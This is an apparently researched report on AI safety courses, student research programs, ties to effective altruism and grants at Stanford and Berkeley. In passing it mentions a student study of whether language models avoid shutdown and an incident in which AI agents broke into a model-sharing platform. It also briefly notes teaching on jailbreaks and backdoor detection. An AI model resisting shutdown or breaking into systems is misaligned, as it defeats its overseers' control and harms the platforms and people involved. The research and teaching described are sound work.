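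Edwards had expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more concerned about AI destroying humanity. He and Luby disagreed about that danger. By 2023, Luby had reordered his AI lessons to help students see the risks as imminent, while Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat. Students in the class could probably hear from a well-informed skeptic, which they could not do in Ngo's core readings.

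The class also led to new programs. Edwards's department created a track in catastrophic risks, and SERI had about 20 undergraduate participants in mid-2020, some from the class and others from Stanford Effective Altruism. The class continues under a new number, COLLEGE 107, and SERI's *Courses* lists it as a four-unit spring offering.

### CS 120, a lecture course on AI safety

A reading list like Ngo's is hard to turn into an ordinary computer science course. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit separate from the Stanford center of almost the same name, made this point when it released its own course. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, it praised Ngo's curriculum as the best conceptual overview of the field but argued that machine learning researchers also needed a course on experimental work, with lectures and assignments. It also objected that most existing materials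 assumed readers were unusually open to the idea that AI threatens human existence. Hendrycks, who developed the new course, put the main discussion of that idea in the last of seven parts, after programming assignments on subjects such as detecting hidden "Trojan" behavior in a model.

Stanford soon had a lecture course too. In 2023, Edwards said that a new postdoctoral fellow would teach a class on alignment in the computer science department. He stressed that it would be "a regular Stanford class", not one taught by students or outside experts. He was probably referring to Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Center for AI Safety who created CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety. Lamparth studies how to interpret AI models and make them more robust. SERI also lists a three-unit course of the same name, STS 10, taught by Lamparth.

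The fall 2024 schedule published by Stanford (2024) listed 19 sessions, with guests due to teach six. Lamparth began with what "safe AI" means and gave an optional review of machine learning. He then lectured on reward functions and human preferences, the effects of training data, and attacks that make AI models misbehave. Later sessions covered how to study a model with and without full access to its inner workings. A lecture near the end covered what intelligence is and whether it "wants" anything, which seems close to the question Ngo's former participant raised.

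Students took a weekly quiz on the lectures and readings. A final project counted for a third of the grade, and two peer reviews counted for a tenth. Quizzes presumably made up most of the remaining 57% or so. The project could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so students with little programming experience could take part. Lamparth also allowed auditors from within the university if the room had space, which a student-initiated course cannot do.

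Lamparth changed about a third of the course for fall 2025. The new schedule from Stanford (2025) included two OpenAI speakers on AI and mental health, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic on "jailbreaks", ways around a model's safeguards. Other guests came from the University of Chicago, UC Berkeley and Transluce, an organization that studies how AI models behave. Attendance at the lecture on intelligence and wanting became optional, and the last two sessions became project work time. Peer review fell to a twelfth of the grade.

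### Two ways to teach the supervision of capable AI

Ngo and Lamparth both covered the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is too difficult for people to check. If people can no longer tell good work from bad, rewarding what looks good to them may train the system to do the wrong thing.

In the 2021 version of his curriculum, Ngo gave a week to methods that break a difficult task into parts that people can judge. He assigned four readings, which he expected to take two hours. One describes a model that summarizes short passages of a book and then summarizes the summaries, so that people can check the work in stages. Two cover iterated amplification, a more general method in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that handle smaller parts of it. The combined answers then become training data for a stronger assistant. The fourth introduces debate, in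 which AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides which is right.

Lamparth taught the subject, usually called scalable oversight, in a single lecture. In 2024 it was the last lecture of the course, and in 2025 it was on 18 November.

| | Ngo's curriculum | CS 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the question | One weekly discussion of 90 minutes | One lecture |
| What comes first | Three weeks on why AGI could be catastrophic, and one on learning from people | Preferences, data, robustness, interpretability and evaluation |
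| Type of reading | Papers, essays and blog posts | Mainly technical research papers |
| Work that students submit or present | An exercise each week and a project of their choice | Weekly quizzes, a final project and two peer reviews |

The readings differ partly in difficulty. Ngo often assigned a blog post about a machine learning paper and recommended the paper only to students with a strong background. Lamparth assigned mainly papers in CS 120 and gave students guides on how to read them. Students who finished CS 120 should therefore have had more practice reading research papers than Ngo's students.

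The courses give existential risk very different weight. Ngo's students read at length about why failure could be catastrophic before they reach the methods for supervising AI. Lamparth promised to discuss "what future risks we might face", but he focused mainly on current methods and their limits, and none of his lecture titles mention extinction or catastrophe. The CS 120 course page names existential risk only in its diversity statement. The teaching staff noted there that white men in rich countries had written much of the literature on the subject, and said they had sought out a broader range of scholars.

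Lecture titles are only a rough guide to what a teacher said, so Lamparth may have discussed catastrophe at length. But a student could do well in CS 120 without accepting that AI might end humanity, because the course gives other reasons to care whether a model is reliable. It therefore suits a wider range of students. Ngo's curriculum is more useful to an organizer who wants to learn whether someone finds the larger argument convincing.

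The grading is weak evidence of how much students learned. Quiz scores would help, but Stanford doesn't publish them, and it is unclear whether anyone compared what students knew or planned to do before and after either course. Lamparth required attendance, but that rule doesn't show how many students enrolled or came. Even a full set of grades wouldn't show whether anyone chose a different career because of what they had read, which may interest student organizers most.

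### A mathematical course on superintelligence

Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is less restrained about existential risk than CS 120. It starts from the premise that AI much smarter than humans could plausibly arrive in a couple of decades or less. Students examine why such a system might depart from its operator's intent and whether that could be catastrophic.

The course shares several ideas with Ngo's curriculum but treats them more mathematically. Its readings include the proposal for AI debate and a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work toward the same goal but only the person knows it. The machine must learn the goal from the person's behavior. Students are expected to have taken a graduate course in machine learning and another course that deals with agents, in a field such as AI or economics. They write opinion,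 review or research papers on the alignment problem.

The course leaves out much of what worries other AI researchers, including bias in current products, misinformation and the deliberate misuse of AI. It also leaves out governance, so a student who wanted to study both technical alignment and policy would need at least one more course.

### Governance courses and the BASIS fellowship

In winter 2025, Lamparth and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science, taught Introduction to AI Governance (STS 14 and CS 134). Edwards and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo were the secondary instructors. The course covered rules within organizations, then national laws, then international agreements. It required no technical background, and Stanford provided a recorded introduction for students new to machine learning.

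On 31 January the instructors gave a lecture on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a widely discussed AI model earlier that month. It is the only session without a detailed description on the course page, which suggests they added it at short notice. In the last week, students considered arguments for and against existential risk, along with the technical advances that AGI might require.

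Students could write a two-page paper for each of eight lectures or one long paper at the end. If they did both, the better result counted. The instructors recommended the short papers because students would get comments on them during the quarter. After marking the long papers, the instructors eased the grading scale so that 86% was enough for an A.

Another governance course began with the dispute about extreme risk. Persily, Reich and colleagues (2025) assigned three texts, 132 pages in all, for the first class of *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that fall. The first, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. The second, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues for thinking of AI as more like earlier technologies. The third, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, covers questions on which experts still disagree.

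The fellowship BASIS planned for the same season did not pair readings that disagree in its opening weeks. It assigned a fraction of the reading, chosen to explain how AI works and what could go wrong. This is partly because BASIS had to fit its readings around its members' other classes, while Persily and colleagues, whose students were taking the course for a grade, could assign 132 pages. But a student group could pair two short articles that disagree without adding to the reading time.

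The Stanford course also required more work afterwards. Students outside the law school wrote a philosophy paper of at least 3,000 words and a policy memo in a group. They also designed a test for an AI model's capability, such as deception. Each assignment counted for 30% of the grade, and attendance counted for the other 10%. Students could use AI tools if they disclosed it, but they failed the course if their submitted work contained anything the tools had fabricated.

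### What students could take in 2025-26

In February 2026, the Stanford Center for AI Safety listed 13 courses for 2025-26 as part of its teaching in the field. Only two had "AI safety" in their titles: CS 120, offered in the fall, and CS 521, a spring seminar that faculty members took turns leading. Most of the others were about robots, navigation and control, in line with the center's research, and one was about AI and mental health.

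SERI lists a governance course in winter and, in spring, Anna Ferl's course on how AI changes people's relations with machines. In spring 2026, Moore and Gottlieb (2026) asked in *How to make a moral agent* whether an AI system can be responsible for a lie and whether it is wrong to lie to one. Jared Moore had also been a guest lecturer in CS 120.

A Stanford student could therefore study AI safety for credit without joining SAIA. When SAIA began, its seminar could fill a gap in the curriculum. Three years later, the group could send members to CS 120 for the technical introduction and spend its own time on mentoring, research or the arguments about catastrophe that Lamparth gave less attention. It is unclear whether its organizers did this.

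Students at Berkeley seem to have had fewer such courses, though this may be partly due to differences in what each university publishes. Will Fithian's interpretability seminar was for graduate students, and it is unclear whether Berkeley had an introductory course for undergraduates like Stanford's CS 120. If it did not, the DeCal and the policy fellowship mattered more at Berkeley than SAIA's reading groups did at Stanford.

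In late November 2026, CS 120's website still showed the previous year's schedule, so it is unclear whether Lamparth taught the course again in fall 2026. Neither university has published enrollment figures for these courses.

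## Reports from the student research programs

By 2023, most student groups taught some version of Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals, but few had much to offer the students who finished it. BASIS knew of no equally common next step for keen students with strong technical skills. Its organizers chose to offer research projects because many of the best students preferred them to another discussion program. A project might also produce something useful, and would give students and organizers some idea of who was suited to research.

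SERI had come to a similar view a year earlier, while recruiting for its own research training program. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, argued that people learn alignment research best by working one-on-one with a mentor, and that reading alone is worse for many. They thought many people had enough talent but lacked a mentor, colleagues or the money to take a risk.

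If that is right, the number of mentors limits how many students a program can train. SERI mostly used established researchers as mentors and would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. BASIS thought graduate students and some of SERI's own trainees could supervise undergraduates if they had a good project idea.

### The first Berkeley round

For SPAR, the Berkeley organizers used SAIA materials that Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher had shared and drew on a similar program at OxAI Safety Hub, an Oxford group. A few weeks before the spring 2023 semester, the organizers wrote to AI safety researchers in and around Berkeley and San Francisco. Twelve agreed to supervise, and BASIS later listed 11 projects.

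Three of the supervisors were at UC Berkeley, three at the nonprofit FAR AI, one at Redwood Research and one at Anthropic. The other four had ties to SERI's training program, now called MATS. MATS lists two of them in its winter 2022-23 cohort, so they were supervising students during or soon after their own training. Their projects included detecting hidden backdoors in small models and testing whether language models "know what they don't know". Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic had students work on open-source software to build the skills that research engineers need.

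Thirty-four people from UC Berkeley and 62 from elsewhere applied to Berkeley's student program. Mentors accepted 17 of the Berkeley applicants (50%) and 21 of the others (34%), so more than half of the participants came from outside Berkeley. At the outside applicants' rate, mentors would have accepted 11 or 12 Berkeley students. Mentors saw the Berkeley applications first, which BASIS acknowledged was an advantage. The order may not explain the whole gap, since some mentors may have preferred students they could meet in person.

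Mentors decided how many students to take and how to choose them, and many interviewed applicants. Most projects required strong experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning, and successful applicants tended to have done machine learning research already. That made supervision easier but made SPAR a difficult next step for someone who had only finished a reading group. The Georgia Tech organizers later found the same gap between their introductory program and the competitive fellowships.

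BASIS tried to narrow the gap by having participants who were new to AI safety take its DeCal course. The organizers believed that combining the course with SPAR made their members much stronger technically, but they gave no test results or comparison with other students.

BASIS and SAIA also held a weekend retreat in Berkeley, where AI safety researchers gave talks and answered students' questions. The semester ended with project presentations. By that summer, BASIS had listed three public write-ups and said the list was incomplete. One, by Simon Lermen, Teun van der Weij and Leon Lang, was about whether language models avoid being shut down. The other two were a paper on misinformation and a comparison of ways to explain neural networks.

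### Can GPT-4 tell when a statement is false?

Kellin Pelrine of FAR AI supervised the misinformation project. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) tested how well GPT-4 could judge whether a statement was true. The team collected 1,957 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Nearly all the ratings came after September 2021, when most of GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was unlikely to have seen them. Two authors translated every statement into French by hand.

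Three people also labeled each statement by whether it gave enough context to check. They judged 449 statements, almost a quarter, impossible to check. For example, nobody can verify what "the senator" said without knowing which senator it was.

When GPT-4 had to answer true or false, it was right 81% of the time. RoBERTa-large, an older language model that the researchers had trained on earlier PolitiFact statements, was right 76% of the time. But about 85% of the statements had one of the three lowest truth ratings, so if those ratings counted as false, a program that called everything false would have beaten both models. GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100 and RoBERTa 64 on a measure that gives true and false statements equal weight.

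The models differed more in which statements they got wrong. GPT-4 was right on 91% of the statements that people could check and 71% of those that were impossible to check. RoBERTa did best on the impossible ones, at 84%. No model can verify those statements, so RoBERTa had probably learned patterns in how PolitiFact chose statements, and those patterns would be useless elsewhere.

GPT-4 did best when it could decline to answer. It declined to judge 906 statements, including 306 of the 449 impossible ones, and got 92% of the rest right. A fact-checking tool built this way would make fewer mistakes but give no verdict on nearly half of the statements. It might also be unreliable from one release to the next. On an older set of statements, accuracy on the true-or-false question fell from 66.5% with a March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 56% with a June version.

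BASIS reported that a student workshop at ACL 2023, a major conference on language processing, had accepted the paper. None of the eight authors gave a Berkeley affiliation. They were at universities in Canada, the Netherlands and Pennsylvania and at the European University Institute. Pelrine and colleagues thanked "Berkeley SPAR" for helping to connect the collaborators and start the project. The paper is good evidence that SPAR could put a research team together, but weak evidence of what Berkeley students learned. Its subject is also not closely related to the loss of control over AI that worries most of the organizers.

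### Three tests for an explanation of a neural network

Erik Jenner, then at UC Berkeley, supervised a literature review on simplified descriptions of computations. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, June 2023) compares three ways of testing whether someone has correctly explained what a neural network does.

Suppose a network determines whether a number is between 5 and 10. A researcher proposes a diagram of how it works, in which one part checks whether the number is at least 5 and another checks whether it is at most 10. To test the diagram, the researcher gives the network the number 7, but replaces the activity in the "at least 5" part with the activity that the number 2 would produce. If the diagram is right, the network should answer no.

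A method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues makes the same replacement in the network and in the diagram, and compares their final answers. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the network's output unchanged if the diagram is right, such as using the activity for 8 in place of the activity for 7. It then checks whether the output changes. It treats each path through the network separately, so different paths can receive different inputs. This makes the test stricter in one respect, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

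The method of locally consistent abstractions checks one step at a time. It uses a translation, written τ, from the network's internal values to the values in the diagram. For each step X, the following should hold:

f_X ∘ τ = τ ∘ f_Π(X)

Here f_X is the diagram's rule for the step, and f_Π(X) is what the matching part of the network computes. Translating the inputs and then following the diagram should give the same result as running the network and then translating its output.

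Each method can accept an explanation that another would reject. Geiger's method and causal scrubbing check only final answers, so they may accept a diagram with invented parts if those parts never affect the answer. Causal scrubbing also accepts any diagram in which all the information matters at every step, because such a diagram allows no replacements. If a network calculates something twice and averages the results, the step-by-step method will often accept a diagram that shows only one of the calculations.

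Jenner and colleagues were not sure that requiring an explanation to pass all three tests would be an improvement, because it is unclear whether a complete explanation has to mention the second copy of a calculation when the first is enough to explain the output. They argued from definitions and small constructed examples and did not test the methods on a large network.

Dylan Xu and Joyee Chen, the students on Jenner's project, were not among the authors, who thanked them for "many conversations" during their SPAR project. Those conversations may have contributed a lot, but a count of SPAR's publications would include this paper without showing how much of the work students did.

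### What went wrong at Berkeley

The organizers had prepared for a much smaller program, and one expected only three to five projects. They had not planned each step of the application process, and they spent much of their time passing emails between mentors and applicants. One person did most of this work, partly because the messages were urgent and partly because the organizers failed to delegate.

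Once the projects began, BASIS left them largely to the mentors. This saved time but made it harder for the organizers to notice when a project was going off track. Organizers at OxAI Safety Hub were more involved in assigning tasks.

SPAR also had no funding. BASIS decided not to apply for any because time was short and similar student programs had failed to get it. SPAR therefore could not immediately reimburse participants for computing costs, which can be a serious obstacle for students who need to run large models.

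### From Berkeley to 55 countries

SPAR announced in November 2024 that Kairos would run the program from the spring 2025 round. Kairos expanded it quickly.

| Round | Projects | Participants | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 11 listed | 38 | 96 |
| Spring 2025 | More than 40 | Not published | Not published |
| Fall 2025 | 80 | 309 | Not published |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | Not published | Probably 2,400 |
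| Fall 2026 | Not published | "Well over 500" expected | 6,000 |

The fall 2025 participants came from 55 countries, according to Kairos. Nearly every project in 2023 was technical, but in fall 2025 Kairos offered more than 30 on AI policy. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) added biosecurity. The projects listed for that round covered how to monitor chip production during a halt to AI development and whether AI systems should have their own money. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of UC Berkeley offered projects on detecting harmful intentions inside AI agents and on testing agents' security. Aaron Scher, who had helped pass SAIA's materials to Berkeley and was now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered several projects on verifying international AI agreements.

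Applications have grown faster than places. Kairos reported 6,000 applications for the fall 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, probably meaning the spring round. If each application came from a different person, 500 places would be enough for about one in 12 applicants, compared with two in five at Berkeley in 2023. The staff thought many of the additional applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones had also risen.

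An applicant's chances at SPAR depend heavily on the project. In fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, and SPAR advised people to apply for several. It also said that many successful participants had no research experience, so at least some projects are now more open to beginners than most of the Berkeley projects were.

SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints, but Kairos's own totals make that doubtful for the earlier rounds. During the fall 2025 round, Kairos's home page, *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, listed more than 800 people supported through SPAR and more than 50 publications. At about four people per project, 800 people would make up about 200 projects. Excluding the 80 then under way, about 120 projects would have produced 50 publications, or about two for every five projects. Kairos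 may have missed some papers, and others may have appeared later.

Some participants publish. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes three SPAR projects with 15 participants between them, and the center expected a publication from each project. Claims made at the end of a round deserve more caution. At its demonstration day in May 2025, SPAR advertised that leading conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, had already accepted projects from that spring. The round had begun only three months earlier, so these were probably workshop papers or work that had started before the round.

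Kairos wants to hire research managers to help SPAR's less experienced mentors, and to put less effort into keeping the program's computing costs down. Both plans look like remedies for the problems at Berkeley.

### How MATS began at Stanford

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) trains AI safety researchers and is better known than either student group. It began as SERI MATS, probably in late 2021, when SERI ran a six-week trial with alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. Each participant finished by explaining and extending an earlier piece of research, usually an online post that Hubinger had picked. SERI expected to publish 10 to 15 of these write-ups in December.

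The second round, in summer 2022, had at least six mentors. Kidd and colleagues expected applicants to know as much about alignment as someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, so a Stanford reading group could prepare a student for the program. Participants spent four weeks reading and discussing a research agenda, then two weeks trying out research with a mentor. If the trial went well, they moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time work. SERI offered $6,000 for the first six weeks and $16,000 for the rest, along with housing and an office.

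A reader, electroswing, objected that the trial could deter cautious undergraduates, because a student who failed it in mid-July would lose half the summer and have little time to find another position. Electroswing suggested shorter trials with two or three mentors, so that one poor match would not end a student's chances.

MATS separated from SERI in 2023. In October 2022, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) announced the third round as SERI's. In June 2023, the grant record in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) still described MATS as SERI's program. By November, Good Ventures recorded support for a collaboration with AI Safety Support and did not mention SERI. In December, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) called the program "formerly SERI MATS". These dates show when the name and formal partner changed, but the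 organizers may have been working independently before then.

By that time MATS had little to do with Stanford undergraduates. In summer 2023, 461 people applied and 60 took part in the main research phase, most of them in person in Berkeley. Only 30% were students. All participants could join discussion groups on Alignment 201, the more advanced sequel to Ngo's curriculum, during their first month. About a quarter attended none of the four meetings and about 15% attended all of them. Many mentors had assigned their own readings, and some had told participants to give the course low priority.

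### What BASIS ran after SPAR left

For fall 2024, BASIS went back to a smaller program for its own students. It planned five projects and called them a chance to "get a taste" of machine learning safety research. Organizers now screened the applications first, planning to send each student's applications to at most two mentors, and the mentor made the final choice. Mentors had done most of the choosing in 2023, so the new process probably took less of their time. BASIS published the plan before the semester, and it is unclear how many students took part or what they produced.

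The policy hackathon in early 2026 was much shorter. Participants had nine days to write their briefs, and BASIS scheduled co-working sessions. That is enough time for students to find out whether they like policy writing, but probably not enough for original research. BASIS did not give the number of entrants or name the winners in its announcement.

### What participants would have done otherwise

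Although BASIS judged university groups by their counterfactual effect, it did not report what SPAR's 38 participants would have done that spring without the program, or what happened to the 58 applicants mentors turned down. Comparing the two groups would give a rough estimate of SPAR's effect, but it would probably be too high, because mentors had picked the people with the most research experience.

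In summer 2023, MATS asked participants what they might have done without the program. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). Thirteen participants would probably have done research with a mentor anyway. One of them expected to have had the same mentor, but remotely and in "a much worse environment".

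Seventeen participants also answered an optional question about how useful their summer would have been without MATS. Nine said "somewhat less" and eight said "much less". This suggests that MATS improved their summer, although the people who chose to answer may have been the most satisfied. But many would have done research anyway, so MATS probably changed how well they worked more often than whether they did research at all.

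Kairos acknowledges that it is hard to be sure how much difference its programs made. It surveys participants before and after the programs, and points out that many had taken part in no other AI safety program. That suggests Kairos often reached people first, but another program might have reached them a few months later, which has probably become more likely as interest in the field has grown. Many 2026 applicants said that recent events had drawn them to AI safety, including the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models.

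## Ties to effective altruism and the record of grants

Effective altruists were organizing Stanford students around existential risk before SAIA existed. Until 2019, Stanford Effective Altruism had one active organizer, Jake McKinnon, and few people came to its weekly discussions. Kuhan Jeyapragasan started running the group in mid-2019. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), he listed SERI among the group's achievements. He credited the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy with making SERI possible, but wrote that the student group had started and run most of SERI's programs.

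SERI had faculty directors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, but members of an EA group organized much of its work, including a summer research internship for 70 people and an online conference with more than 1,000 attendees. Jeyapragasan spent about 40 hours a week on EA while finishing a master's degree. A community building grant paid for his time, probably from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports EA groups and had a community building grants program.

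Jeyapragasan advised organizers to advertise aggressively, meet promising members one-on-one and value deep involvement over attendance. He judged a group mainly by how many members joined the wider EA community and planned their careers around doing the most good. SAIA later used many of the same methods. Gabe Mukobi kept the emphasis on careers when he planned SAIA, but did not ask members to join a movement.

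### Why SAIA left the EA group

During the 2021-22 academic year, Stanford Effective Altruism spent more and more of its time on AI. Besides the dinners with AI speakers and the spring reading group, it held retreats on alignment and a watch party for Rob Miles's AI safety videos. It also spent a weekend on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Core members asked for more of this.

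After the change, some members told the organizers that the group sometimes seemed to be only about AI, with no space for other causes. Meanwhile, the AI events drew students whom the group's usual outreach had missed. The organizers decided that a separate group could help with both problems. SAIA would take over most of the AI activities and recruit students who had no interest in EA, and Stanford Effective Altruism could go back to comparing causes.

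The split alone could not help members who had decided that AI was the most pressing problem but felt unable to work on it. Mukobi designed most of his plan for SAIA's core members with them in mind.

The two groups stayed close. Stanford Effective Altruism would send SAIA students who finished its introductory program and were interested in AI, and EA groups might take on some of SAIA's work. Mukobi had joined the EA group when his main concern was animal welfare. He at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, according to the Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The article also reported that SERI sponsored a student AI safety club, presumably SAIA, but did not say whether the sponsorship meant money, rooms or only official recognition.

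It is unclear whether the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative (BASIS) also grew out of an EA group. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that many of the roughly 70 university AI safety groups began that way and have since become more independent, so a similar origin at Berkeley is plausible. But the early ties that BASIS reported were with researchers, a faculty advisor and other AI safety groups. The EA Forum's directory lists BASIS as a group for a single cause, with a description that does not mention EA. The listing suggests that the organizers wanted effective altruists to find them, but it is weak evidence that Berkeley's EA group founded BASIS.

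### Recruiting without naming EA

Mukobi wrote that SAIA would reach students "without the direct EA association", which he thought might put some of them off. His September 2022 email to Stanford students accordingly did not mention EA.

The Washington Post mentioned this omission just after describing two scandals in EA: the racist message by Nick Bostrom and the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and Bostrom's message surfaced in January 2023, both after the email. The scandals therefore don't explain the omission, though a reader could easily conclude from the article that Mukobi was hiding an embarrassing connection. Mukobi had also explained his reasons in a public post that summer.

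Critics who suspect concealment can find better evidence in what funders and organizers wrote for each other. In August 2022, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained why they wanted to fund student groups that were not about EA. Zabel mainly argued that most people already think human extinction would be terrible and would want to prevent it if it could plausibly happen within a century, "no fancy philosophy needed". She doubted that people who first learned about AI risk outside EA would choose EA as the best way to recruit others.

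However, she thought the AI safety name would make spending look better. People associate AI with the well-paid technology industry, so they would find it less strange for an AI safety group to pay its organizers well. An EA group has more spending to justify, because it implicitly claims to know the best use of money.

Jeyapragasan, who had left Stanford and helped set up MIT's AI safety group, made a similar argument in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) ("CB" stands for community building). AI safety programs at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programs, with similar publicity. He believed the pattern at Stanford was similar, though probably less extreme. He also wrote that effective altruists did much of the organizing and had written much of the reading, so participants would meet them anyway and some would come to sympathize with their ideas.

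That last point is uncomfortable for organizers who say the EA connection is irrelevant. A student who signs up for a seminar on AI safety may not expect it to teach a way of ranking the world's problems. But Jeyapragasan also thought that many, perhaps most, of the people working full-time on existential risk from AI were not mainly motivated by concern for all people, including future generations. If he was right, a first email about AI safety doesn't particularly need to mention EA. Hiding their funding or their own views from students who asked them for career advice would be more serious, but there is no evidence that SAIA's organizers did this.

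Leaving EA out could also hurt the field. Jeyapragasan worried that firm ethical commitments might matter more than he thought in getting people to change careers permanently. Some readers of his essay knew people who had gone through AI safety programs and then worked on making AI more powerful, because they could not or would not find safety jobs. The MIT figures count only applications, so they don't show whether students who arrive without an EA outlook stay in the field as long.

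Organizers still disagree about how separate AI safety groups should be from effective altruism (EA) groups. In *AI Safety University Organizing*, some feared that EA would keep away students curious about AI safety, while others valued the motivation and shared organizers that an EA group can provide. At a workshop, organizers voted 9 to 3.5 against the claim that joint social events or work sessions with an EA club were fine, and 8 to 0.5 for trying to collaborate with a campus AI ethics club. The two votes covered different kinds of contact, but the organizers seem to have been more worried about EA's reputation than about disagreement with AI ethics students. One suggested compromise was an occasional joint event.

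Effective altruists were also debating their ties to AI safety. CEA's groups team defended its work in *Why EA community building*, arguing that EA groups are still the right choice for many organizers. The team also hoped to share data and advice with AI safety groups. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, called it an open question whether EA should keep enlarging the AI safety field or become separate from it.

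### Grants for Stanford and Berkeley

Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped start, was funding this work at Stanford before SERI had a name. It recommended $250,000 in December 2019 for Luby and Edwards to build on their class about human extinction, and $1.5 million over two years for SERI in January 2021. It later recommended another $630,000 in general support, which SERI could spend as it liked.

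SERI's summer fellowships had separate funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for students' stipends in 2021, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* describes a $400,000 grant the next year. Both grants went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Stanford University | $250,000 | Student research and a speaker series |
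| January 2021 | SERI | $1,500,000 | Student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support |
| March 2021 | BERI, for SERI | $210,000 | Stipends for summer research fellows |
| June 2022 | BERI, for SERI | $400,000 | Summer fellowships with mentors |
| November 2023 | SERI | $630,000 | General support |
| Total | | $2,990,000 | |

None of these grants was specifically for SAIA, and about two-thirds of the money came before SAIA existed. The $610,000 for summer fellowships was meant for individual students and the program that matched them with mentors. If the 2021 grant paid equal stipends to all 70 interns Jeyapragasan counted, each would have received $3,000. The other $2.38 million went to faculty-directed programs. Some of it may have reached SAIA through SERI's sponsorship, but Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown.

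The first two grants were both for student education, and faculty support was only one of several purposes of the largest grant, so faculty direction did not mean that professors received most of the benefit. Members of Stanford Effective Altruism ran many of SERI's programs, so the money probably gave the group a larger role on campus even when none of it entered the group's own budget.

The total also leaves out the research training program that became MATS. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for SERI MATS, again through BERI, and another $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*. Those grants bring the total for SERI's work to about $4.19 million, but MATS accepted people from well beyond Stanford, so including it makes the university's student programs look better funded than they were. Longterm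 Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* describes a $6,500 grant to Stanford professor Dorsa Sadigh for the travel costs of speakers at a seminar she led.

Good Ventures lists a $227,000 grant to UC Berkeley for BASIS's work on education, research and policy, the clearest example of a grant to a student AI safety group. The listing has no award date, but it was public by October 2025. BASIS had no funding for SPAR in spring 2023, so the grant probably came after that. Open Philanthropy described $7,500 a year as a typical group budget, and at that rate the grant would last about 30 years. BASIS therefore probably needed it for something other than food and books, such as staff or research costs. It is unclear how BASIS spent the money or how many years it was meant to cover.

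Organizers at both universities also received money through a program for individuals. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* reports about $7.58 million in grants from 2022 to 2025. The recipients organized groups on AI safety, EA and related subjects in roughly 130 listed places, including Stanford University, Stanford Law School and UC Berkeley. That averages about $58,000 per place, but actual amounts probably varied a lot. Open Philanthropy did not publish a figure for each campus or say which groups at Stanford it supported, so the Stanford money may have gone to SAIA, the EA group or both.

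Other Bay Area donors may have contributed. The Washington Post named Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried as donors who had promoted concern about AI, but it did not connect any of them to SAIA or BASIS. Mukobi had expected his costs to be within the range of an ordinary grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement. *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* explains that the fund stopped accepting applications from EA university groups and suggested that organizers apply to Open Philanthropy. In 2022 CEA also ended its programs paying organizers at selected universities, and referred people who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy's new fellowships. Student organizers then had fewer funders to apply to, although more money was available than before.

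### How much organizers were paid

The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that undergraduate leaders could earn up to $80,000 a year from a new Open Philanthropy fellowship. According to the article, the fellowship also covered group expenses of up to $100,000 a year and gave each leader $14,500 toward health insurance. A reader could reasonably infer that a Stanford club president might earn a full salary.

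Open Philanthropy had two fellowships with different terms. The University Organizer Fellowship paid students for part-time work and could also support full-time organizers. The Century Fellowship was a two-year program for a small number of people early in their careers. It offered fellows at least $100,000 a year, a health insurance stipend of $14,050 and $10,000 for personal development. Fellows who supported student groups also got $100,000 a year for group expenses. But they had to work full-time, which generally ruled out undergraduates.

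The Post's figures for insurance and expenses are close to the terms of the Century Fellowship, and its $80,000 figure matches a full-time figure for organizers. The article may have combined the terms of the two programs, or the organizer fellowship may have offered similar benefits to full-time staff in 2023.

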